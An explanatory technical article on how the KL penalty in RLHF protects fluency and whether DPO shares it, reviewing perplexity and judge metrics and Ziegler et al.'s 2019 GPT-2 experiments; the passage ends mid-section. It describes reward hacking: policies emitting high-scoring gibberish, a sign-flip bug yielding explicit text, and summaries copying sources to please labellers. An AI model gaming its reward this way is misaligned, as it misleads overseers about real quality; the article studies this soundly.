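# Loss of fluency in KL-regularised RLHF, and whether direct preference optimisation shows it too

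## What the KL penalty does and how fluency is measured

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give answers that people prefer. Developers ask people to compare answers, fit a second model, called the reward model, to those comparisons, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model only approximates human taste, so a language model trained hard against it can drift into text that scores highly but reads badly, with repeated phrases, odd wording, or meaningless strings.

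The usual defence is a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations used this penalty as of 2026. His examples of failed training include repeated text, switches between languages, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely incorrect answer. Fluency means how far a text reads as grammatical, natural language, whether or not it is true or useful, so the incorrect mathematics may still be fluent.

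Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In theory it has the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty, so one might expect it to show the same loss of fluency or to have the same protection against it.

### Three stages and one objective

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes the standard RLHF pipeline in three stages and traces it to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019).

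In the first stage, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. In the second, that model writes pairs of answers to each prompt x, and people mark which one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model r(x,y), which gives an answer y a single number. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

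Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. These predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt doesn't change them. DPO's derivation uses this property.

The third stage is the reinforcement learning. The model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes π, produces answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts it to maximise

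E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

The first term is the average score of the answers the policy writes. The second is its drift from the reference model π_ref, multiplied by the KL coefficient β. For one prompt, the drift is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

with the average again taken over answers that the policy itself writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Estimating it is easy. The program samples an answer, adds up the log-probabilities that each model gives to its tokens, and subtracts one total from the other. Because the average runs over the policy's own answers, the cost is high when the policy often writes things the reference model finds improbable. Dropping some of the reference model's habits costs comparatively little.

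Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. It also keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is valid. In their style experiments, where people judged only the style of a continuation, the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. They either fixed β or let a controller adjust it during training to hold drift at a chosen level.

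### What the best possible policy looks like

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

or, leaving out the constant, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

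β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence.

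A small invented example shows what this implies for fluency. Suppose only three texts are possible. The reference model gives a neutral, fluent text probability 0.90, a positive, fluent text 0.0999, and a piece of gibberish 0.0001. Developers want positive text. Their reward model has a flaw, and scores the three texts 0, 2 and 6. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

| Policy | Neutral, fluent | Positive, fluent | Gibberish | Average score | KL from reference (nats) |
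|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 76.7% | 23.1% | 0.2% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 53.6% | 44.0% | 2.4% | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 71.9% | 4.80 | 6.48 |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 mostly has the effect the developers hoped for, as the share of positive text nearly doubles and gibberish stays rare. Lowering it further to 0.5 puts most of the probability on gibberish and reduces the share of positive text. The average score rises throughout, so anyone tracking only that score would miss the increase in gibberish.

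The abrupt change comes from the exponential. A policy that wrote only gibberish would be log(1/0.0001) ≈ 9.2 nats from the reference model. At β = 1 the KL penalty would be 9.2 points, which is more than gibberish's score of 6. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 4.6, which is less than the score. Gibberish overtakes the positive text when β falls below about 0.58.

The penalty discourages any text to which the reference model assigns low probability, whether or not it is fluent. It therefore protects fluency only to the extent that the reference model assigns disfluent text low probability. The value of β also means little without the reward scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so β = 0.1 can impose very different constraints in two experiments whose reward scales differ. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting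 model's outputs. A real training run may also stop well short of the optimum.

Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts tied for the top score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward model. If we correct the flaw in the three-text example by scoring gibberish 0, then as β approaches zero the optimal policy writes the positive text every time, so its output is fluent but has no variety. Lost variety can therefore come from the objective alone, whereas lost fluency at the optimum also requires a reward model that overrates bad text. In practice the two often occur together. Korbak and colleagues cite this kind of degeneration in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code, where the usual evidence is perplexity, entropy and repetition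 counts.

### From the same optimum to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the formula for π* and reads it backwards. Solved for the reward, it is

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Every reward function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy's log-ratios against the reference model determine the reward up to the term β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both.

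The three-text example confirms this. At β = 1, the positive text's log-ratio is log(0.440/0.0999) ≈ 1.48 and the neutral text's is log(0.536/0.90) ≈ −0.52. Their difference is 2.0, which equals the gap between the two texts' scores.

Rafailov and colleagues then replace the unknown π* with the model they want to train, π_θ, and choose its parameters to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

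L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

Direct preference optimisation trains the language model through binary classification on pairs of answers. Each training step raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without that weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

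DPO keeps the coefficient β from the RLHF objective but uses it differently. In the PPO version, training repeatedly samples from the current policy and penalises its drift from the reference model on those samples. The DPO loss has no such penalty. It constrains the difference between two log-ratios on a fixed set of pairs, so the trained model can depart from the optimum the two methods share. We therefore can't tell from the derivation whether DPO keeps a model fluent, and have to measure the text it generates.

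### Two quantities with the name perplexity

The most common automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. For a text of m tokens and a scoring model q,

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) · Σ log q(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. Researchers measure fluency with two quite different procedures that both use the perplexity formula.

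One way to measure fluency is to score the trained model's text with a frozen outside model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to steer a model towards or away from a topic, uses OLMo2-13B as the scorer. The scorer should be an outside model because training may have distorted the trained model's own probabilities, and a model stuck in a loop may assign very high probability to the text it is repeating.

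The other procedure measures the probability that the trained model gives to a fixed set of reference texts. *Back to Basics* (2024), a comparison of reinforcement learning methods for RLHF, measures fluency this way, using the perplexity of the preferred answers in a test set. Because the model didn't write these texts, the measure can get worse while the model's own writing stays fluent. In the three-text example with the flaw corrected, the optimum at β = 0.5 gives 86% probability to the positive text and 14% to the neutral one, down from 90%. Practically everything this policy writes is fluent, but if the test set consisted of neutral text, the result would look like a large loss of fluency.

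Scoring a model on reference text can also miss a loss of fluency. The model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. A tendency to fall into loops after 50 tokens may therefore barely affect the score.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set out the difference mathematically. Write P for the distribution of real text, M for the model under test and R for the outside scorer. The logarithm of each perplexity, multiplied by the length of the text, splits into two parts:

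- real text scored by the model under test: H(P) + KL(P ‖ M)
- the model's text scored by the outside scorer: H(M) + KL(M ‖ R)

H is entropy, the amount of variety in a distribution. In the upper line, H(P) is a property of the test set and is the same for every model, so a lower perplexity means a closer match to real text. In the lower line, H(M) depends on the model under test. That model's perplexity can fall because its text is more like the scorer's or because its text is less varied, and perplexity alone doesn't show which. A model that always emits the scorer's most probable sequence gets the lowest possible perplexity, lower than even a perfect copy of the scorer would get.

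Unlike this second perplexity, the KL penalty also takes the policy's entropy into account. If the scorer is the reference model, KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the total log-perplexity of the policy's text minus the policy's entropy. This subtraction is what Ziegler and colleagues meant by an entropy bonus. Training only for low perplexity under the reference model would make the policy collapse, whereas training only for low KL would leave it where it started.

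### How repetition earns a good perplexity

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, showed that damaging good text can lower its perplexity. They used the large version of GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of well-edited Wikipedia articles. Repeating the last five tokens of each passage twelve times lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 8.35, and perplexity did not rise for any passage.

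In their mildest test, repeating only the final token once lowered average perplexity from 412 to 235, even though perplexity rose for 70% of the passages. A few extreme texts must have dominated the mean, so average perplexity can move in the opposite direction to the perplexity of most texts.

In the same experiments, perplexity depended on length and punctuation. Passages shorter than 25 tokens mostly scored in the hundreds, and values became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. One sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77.3, another scored 187.9, and the two joined together scored 60.6. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280 (on a slightly different selection of passages). When two chat models give answers of different lengths, the difference in their perplexity therefore partly reflects length.

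Franca and Tong took the argument to an extreme with four text generators that involve no training. They studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Developers of these models rely heavily on generated-text perplexity. One of the four generators, Periodic-64, cycles through the 64 most common tokens of a corpus in order of frequency. On 128-token passages from LM1B, a standard news corpus, its perplexity under the outside scorer was 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text from the corpus and 72.1 for the best trained diffusion model in the comparison.

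Repetition may explain how word salad can get such a low perplexity. A passage of 128 tokens holds a 64-token list exactly twice. The overall perplexity is the geometric mean of the perplexities of the two halves. If the scorer predicts the second half almost perfectly, with a perplexity close to 1, an overall perplexity of 29.4 is compatible with about 860 on the first half, since 29.4² ≈ 864.

The trick doesn't always beat real text. On OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, with 1,024-token passages, a 400-token version scored 19.6 and real text scored 17.1, where lower is better. The 400-token version still scored slightly better than Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes recognisable English and scored 20.7.

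The KL penalty probably shares this weakness of perplexity. Once a loop has begun, the reference model also assigns high probability to its continuation. If it gives each further token of the loop a probability of 0.9, a policy that gives those tokens a probability of 1 adds at most 0.11 nats per token to the KL divergence. The penalty for continuing the loop is therefore small, even though the penalty for starting it may be large. None of these experiments measured the effect inside an RLHF run, and a stronger reference model might assign a lower probability to continuing a loop than GPT-2 did.

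Low perplexity can mislead as a measure of fluency even when the text isn't repetitive. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal narratives written by people with versions rewritten by AI systems, using a small GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of both. The human originals averaged 22.8, while rewrites averaged 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lower scores show that the rewrites were more predictable to a language model, but they don't show that the originals were less fluent.

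The most direct check of perplexity as a measure of fluency comes from Macocco and colleagues. They pushed eight models (four in two versions each) towards chosen topics by prompting, fine-tuning or altering internal activations, and compared perplexity under an outside model with fluency as judged by a large language model. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation was zero. Perplexity was misleading for both repetitive and original text. One model, pushed towards the topic of carrots, repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is highly predictable and so has low perplexity. Another, asked to describe a sound with socks as its topic, compared rustling fabric to the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer. Macocco and colleagues cite that sentence as fluent text with high perplexity because it is original. This was not an RLHF experiment, and perplexity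 might do better where models repeat themselves less, but the result makes it hard to accept perplexity alone as evidence of fluency.

### Counting repeated words

Repetition is easy to count directly. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Distinct-n does the same for runs of n consecutive words, or n-grams. *Mirostat* (2020), a paper on sampling text at a chosen level of predictability, turns the ratio round and reports percentage repetition:

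(1 − distinct n-grams / total n-grams) × 100

The carrot sentence has ten words, six of them different, for a type-token ratio of 0.6. Written ten times in a row, it has a hundred words but still only six different ones, so the ratio falls to 0.06. Macocco and colleagues found that this crude measure tracked judged fluency far better than perplexity did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. However, a garbled sentence with no repeated words gets the maximum ratio of 1, and they caution that the measure may not stay sensitive enough once methods damage text in subtler ways than looping.

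Ordinary prose has to reuse pronouns and conjunctions, so some repetition is normal, and the ratio of distinct words to total words falls as a text gets longer, whatever its quality. A low ratio within one answer indicates looping, but across thousands of pooled answers it mostly reflects the size of the pool and how similar the answers are. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, report two such ratios for the same film-review continuations, generated by GPT-2 before any reinforcement learning. The pooled distinct-1 was 0.042, while the mean segmental type-token ratio, which averages over short stretches of equal length, was 0.682.

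Entropy has a similar weakness. The 400-token cyclic generator on OpenWebText had the highest word-level entropy in Franca and Tong's comparison, 5.93 against 5.48 for real text, because it uses many different tokens about equally often, yet it produces the same passage every time. Measuring the variety at each position across many passages reveals this repetition. But neither measure detects the problem with another of their generators, which fills the first half of a passage with random words and then copies it into the second half.

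Some authors combine measures. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a Fluency-Diversity Rate, which divides the square of distinct-2 by the natural logarithm of perplexity. A normal text with distinct-2 of 0.9 and perplexity 20 gets 0.27, while a looping text with distinct-2 of 0.2 gets 0.025 despite its lower perplexity of 5. Squaring distinct-2 penalises repetition heavily, but the exponent is a judgement about how much repetition should matter, and a different one could change which of two models ranks higher.

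### Ratings by people and by other models

Human readers can recognise garbled text that word counts miss, but they often disagree, and their ratings depend heavily on the question they are asked. Ramamurthy and colleagues asked three people to rate the coherence of each of 100 continuations per model. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.21. Averages over 300 ratings can still separate models when the difference is large, but single ratings carry very little information, and small differences in the averages are weak evidence.

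Coherence is also broader than fluency, since a grammatical continuation can go off topic. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), which studied artificial customer-service dialogues, rated separately whether the content made sense and whether it was fluent, human-written Estonian. On the fluency scale, a 3 meant that the messages could pass as written by fluent speakers, a 2 allowed one or two odd wordings or grammar mistakes, and a 1 meant several of these in text that still resembled Estonian.

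Fluency is also hard to judge from short excerpts. In Franca and Tong's human study, nine people compared 35-word openings from twelve trained generators and from real web text. Two generators scored higher than the real text. Each generator had only a few dozen comparisons, so Franca and Tong treat the ratings only as broad tiers. Raters who see only 35 words also can't detect a loop that starts at word 200.

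Large language models now do much of this rating, because they are cheap and can rate every text. Where researchers have checked their ratings of English fluency, they agree fairly well with human ratings. Macocco and colleagues had a model judge fluency from 0 to 2, and rated about 1,200 of the same texts themselves without knowing which model wrote them. The judge and the humans gave the same score to 1,004 texts and were two points apart on only 15. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62. On a small shared set, the human raters' agreement with one another, averaged over all the qualities they rated, was 0.82.

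The results depend on which judge is used. Three of the four judges that Franca and Tong tried rated every untrained generator below every trained model. The fourth often rated both texts in a pair as poor, and its ratings were almost unrelated to human ratings. The best of the four had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human ratings. A judge that reads one text or one pair at a time cannot detect that a model gives everyone the same answer.

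Model judges are weaker in languages with little training data, and fluency seems to suffer more than grammar. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness of the language, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On correctness, the judges ranked a basic GPT-2 above a much larger Russian model that native speakers preferred. Asking judges to compare answers instead of scoring them may help. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one evaluation in which models and people agreed fairly well on pairs of answers (an average kappa of 0.49) and less well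 on direct scores, especially in Bengali and Odia.

Most papers on RLHF and DPO ask their judges which of two answers is better. *Back to Basics*, for instance, uses GPT-4 as a stand-in for human preference and reports how often each method's answers win. This win rate depends on accuracy, helpfulness, tone and length as well as fluency. It can rise while a model's prose gets slightly worse, and it may be low because the answers are wrong, even if they are fluent.

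## GPT-2 trained with and without a KL penalty, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, experimented on GPT-2, which is small by current standards. They used the version with 774 million parameters for their main runs and one with 124 million for some controlled tests. For the style tasks, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of fiction. They then gave it story excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, and it continued each one for 24 tokens, usually a sentence or two.

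The controlled tests needed a reward that a program could compute exactly, so Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier instead of human judges. They trained it on Amazon reviews to predict whether a review was positive, and used its log-odds to score story continuations. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 8 means a 99.97% probability of being positive. They ran PPO either directly on this score or on a reward model fitted to simulated human choices, which always favoured the continuation with the higher score. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, training on the reward model worked nearly as well as training on the score itself.

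### Gibberish with a near-perfect score

GPT-2 wrote gibberish when it was trained on the classifier's score without a KL penalty. The paper shows two continuations for each of three story openings, and all six read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", even though one opening was about a woman's love for a man and another about an aircraft that had exploded. The average score was about +8.0. Words like "easily" and "instantly" are probably common in good product reviews, and training only on reviews gave the classifier little basis for learning that a string of such words isn't a good review.

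Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards only variety, and set a target of 30 nats. Over 24 tokens, that is 1.25 nats per token, about the same variety as choosing evenly among 3.5 tokens at each position. The continuations now differed from one another but were still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly"), and the average score was again about +8.0.

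The entropy bonus failed because entropy is only one of the two terms in the KL penalty, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates in a lemma. The other term, the average log-probability of the policy's text under the reference model, penalises gibberish. If the reference model gave each of 24 gibberish tokens a probability of one in a thousand, this term would be about −166 nats. Even with 30 nats of entropy to offset it, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model would be about 136 nats, whereas the style experiments with human judges allowed 6 or 10.

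Ziegler and colleagues give no perplexity or fluency ratings for these runs, though the loss of fluency is obvious from the samples. The samples show what happens with no penalty, but not how fluency declines as the penalty weakens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports human ratings of a larger model across a range of KL coefficients, but for general quality rather than fluency. Ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. A coefficient of 2 presumably did badly because it kept the model too close to its starting point, which needn't involve any loss of fluency.

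### Why maximising reward alone ends in a few texts

The six identical continuations are an extreme case of the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. Average reward is a weighted sum, Σ π(y)r(y). Moving one percentage point of probability from a text that scores 2 to a text that scores 6 raises the sum by 0.04, whether the higher-scoring text has 1% of the probability or 98%. Because such a move always raises the average reward, nothing in the objective stops the collapse partway.

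Better exploration wouldn't help, because Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum would be the same even if training sampled uniformly from every possible text. They trace the problem to treating a language model as a policy meant to find the best action, when a generative model should represent a whole range of texts. Under this argument, GPT-2 could still have learned a different best text for each story opening, but PPO seems to have found one string that scored well after any of them.

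With the KL penalty, the gain from extra probability shrinks as a text becomes more common. Apart from a constant, the marginal value of text y is

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

and the optimal policy makes this equal for every text. In the three-text example from the previous section, at β = 1, it comes to about 0.52 for the neutral text, the positive text and the gibberish alike. As a text's probability approaches zero its marginal value grows without limit, so the optimal policy never completely drops anything the reference model could write. That guarantee is weak in practice, because a probability of one in a trillion satisfies it.

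Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation and summarisation, which might seem to need only a single best output. The distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and a model's single most probable output is often poor. They credit the success of RLHF more to the divergence term than to reward maximisation. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without the term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimises a divergence but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

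Later papers complicate this picture, mostly on variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that settle on a few of many equally rewarded solutions, although keeping them all would give the same objective value. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that KL-regularised methods are themselves prone to narrowing. They minimise KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy, and this direction of the divergence only weakly penalises a policy for leaving out good answers. If π* divided its probability evenly between two separate groups of good answers, a policy that reproduced only one group would have a divergence of just log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

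*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) still found the penalty useful. In its planning tasks, responses kept getting less varied without a KL term, and adding one preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. None of these three results concerns fluency, and a policy can lose half its good answers and still produce natural prose.

### Reward plotted against KL

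With a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate how well an ideal training algorithm would do. Using the 124-million-parameter model, they sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each one by exp(r/β), following the formula for the optimal policy. The weighted average of the scores estimates that policy's reward. They repeated this for different values of β to get a curve of the highest reward available at each KL, and plotted their PPO runs against it.

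The slope of such a curve at any point is β, so β is the score gained per additional nat of KL at that point. In the three-text example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raised the optimal policy's average score by 3.78 and its KL by 5.97 nats. That is 0.63 points per nat, which lies between the two values of β, as expected.

After 2 million training episodes, the number used in the main experiments, the PPO runs scored significantly below the estimated optimum for their KL. Training for longer mostly closed the gap. A policy below the optimum has drifted further than it needed to for its score, so some of the drift in a run of 2 million episodes did not increase reward. KL is therefore an imperfect guide to how training has changed the text, since two policies with a KL of 10 nats can differ in score and presumably in how natural they sound.

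The estimate also becomes impractical at high KL. A typical text from a policy 10 nats away is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more probable under that policy than under the reference model. At 20 nats the factor is 485 million, so sampling from the reference model would almost never produce such a text. The PPO runs kept gaining reward at KL values too high for Ziegler and colleagues to compute the estimate in practice.

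According to the chart's caption, allowing more drift brings higher reward "at the cost of less natural samples". The chart plots only the classifier's score, so the claim about naturalness depends on reading the samples.

### A controller for the KL coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. They don't explain why. One likely reason is that the runs stopped short of the optimum at different places, since runs that reached the optimum for the same reward function would all have the same KL. If the runs also trained separate reward models, small differences between those models could change the KL a lot. In the three-text example at β = 0.6, raising the reward model's score for gibberish from 5 to 6 increases the optimal policy's KL from the reference model from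 1.7 to 3.5 nats.

Their remedy was to choose the KL in advance and let β vary. After each measurement, a controller computes the relative error, limits it to 20% in either direction, and adjusts β:

eₜ = clip((KL(πₜ ‖ π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ(1 + K_β eₜ), with K_β = 0.1

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 9 nats β falls by 1%. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, where KL is zero, so the controller begins by lowering β. It also reacts slowly, since doubling β takes 35 consecutive updates at the maximum rate.

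Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the style experiments, explains that the released code deducts the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score only at the last. The per-token deduction links the penalty to the tokens that caused the drift. In one sample logged on GitHub from a rerun of the experiment, a sentence about a blonde girl making a hideous face scored 3.29 and had a log-ratio of 11.87 nats, so at β = 0.15 its total reward was 3.29 − 0.15 × 11.87 = 1.51. The sentence is fluent, but the penalty removed more than half of its score.

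In the reproduction, KL reached 17.5 nats in one sentiment run with the larger GPT-2 XL, although the controller's target was 6. Hugging Face attributes the spike to PyTorch's version of the Adam optimiser, which makes larger changes to the model's weights early in training than the TensorFlow version OpenAI had used. The controller changes β by at most about 2% at a time, so it can't do much about a sudden jump.

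Even a controller that holds its target exactly limits only the average KL across samples. A policy could copy the reference model nine times out of ten and otherwise write one gibberish string, to which the reference model gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Its KL would be about 9.7 nats, so it would meet a target of 10 even though a tenth of its output was gibberish.

Adaptive coefficients weren't new in 2019. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 course lecture, that an early variant of PPO doubled or halved its coefficient to keep the KL near a target. Ramamurthy and colleagues later reused the 2019 controller with K_β generally set to 0.2, and PyTorch documents a version of it. Most developers have since moved to a small fixed β, according to Lambert, and many recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL term. Those recipes usually reward answers that a program can check, and such checks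 are much harder to over-optimise against than a reward model.

### Story continuations at 6 and 10 nats

For the experiments with human judges, Ziegler and colleagues set the controller to 10 nats (0.42 per token) for positive sentiment and 6 nats (0.25 per token) for vivid description. They trained the 774-million-parameter model on 5,000 human comparisons, each among four continuations. The trained model beat the original GPT-2 in 88% of contexts on sentiment and 86% on description, and it beat a model trained with the Amazon classifier in 77% of contexts.

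These percentages concern only style, so evidence about fluency must come from the printed samples, which are mostly ordinary story prose. In one opening, three people walk up to a police counter. The sentiment model continues the story with the constable standing up and smiling, "obviously pleased to see them".

The samples contain small lapses. One contains the phrase "a good heart man", and the classifier-trained model writes twice in a row that someone was a real hero. Variety also seems to have narrowed. Of the nine sentiment continuations in the appendix from the model trained on human comparisons, seven contain a smile, while none of the original model's nine do. Nine samples are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that at 10 nats the model still wrote grammatically, though with less variety.

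### The flipped sign

In their "Challenges" section, Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug, introduced while reorganising the code, that flipped the sign of the reward. They say that this would normally produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

Taken literally this is puzzling, because reversing both terms of r − β log(π/π_ref) would reward drift. The account makes sense if the bug reversed the whole expression and also reversed the KL term inside it, which restored that term to its proper sign. The model was then maximising

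−r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

and the optimal policy was proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(−r(x,y)/β). In other words, it was the reference model tilted towards whatever people liked least.

Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the opening. The paper described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), repeats the story and the suggested remedy, a cord like the one on Toyota's assembly lines that would let any labeller stop the process.

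This is an anecdote about one run, without counts or scores, but the mechanism is clear. The KL penalty contains no information about which fluent texts people want, so it protects a model's grammar whether the reward is correct or inverted. It may have made the bug harder to catch automatically. A perplexity monitor or a repetition count would probably flag the "These These These" model at once, but might not flag well-formed explicit prose.

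### Summaries that copied whole sentences

The summarisation experiments had no such bug, but the models still learned a shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and CNN and Daily Mail articles in up to 75 tokens, using 60,000 human comparisons for each dataset. Here they fixed β at 0.03 for Reddit and 0.1 for news. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news.

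| Model | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human comparisons | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then human comparisons | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The usual checks for degeneration would have missed the copying, because a sentence lifted from a news article is usually fluent and the trained models rarely repeated themselves within a summary. Copying also kept the summaries accurate, as the table shows. The Reddit model was somewhat selective about what it copied. It began its summary with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hi" or "okay".

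The labellers' habits probably contributed. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and OpenAI suspected that people working fast had simply chosen whichever summary copied. The labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, although the researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

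The KL penalty did little to discourage copying, and a rough calculation suggests why. The original GPT-2 already copied about 8.3% of its sentences on news. Raising that share to 97.5% can add as little as 2.3 nats of KL divergence per sentence, if the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among copied sentences. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.23 points of reward, where one point is a standard deviation of the original model's scores. On Reddit the minimum is about 1.7 nats, or 0.05 points at β = 0.03. If the reward model scored copied sentences modestly higher, the gain would outweigh either penalty.

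The copying result may depend on details of the training. Hugging Face found the summarisation code brittle and had difficulty reproducing the behaviour, even though the reward rose. In the original experiments, supervised training on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. The model's summaries were then more original but much less accurate, often because it swapped names or combined sentences wrongly while paraphrasing.

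## Film-review continuations at five levels of KL control, 2022

Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish samples without a KL penalty and readable ones with it, but did not quantify fluency. In 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a similar task with no KL control and with three strengths of it. They measured perplexity and vocabulary for each setting and for GPT-2 before this training.

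The experiment used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The model received up to 64 tokens of an IMDB film review and had to continue it for 48 tokens as positively as possible, even if the reviewer disliked the film. The reward came from DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise positive reviews. Its score appears to be a probability, so it can't go above 1.

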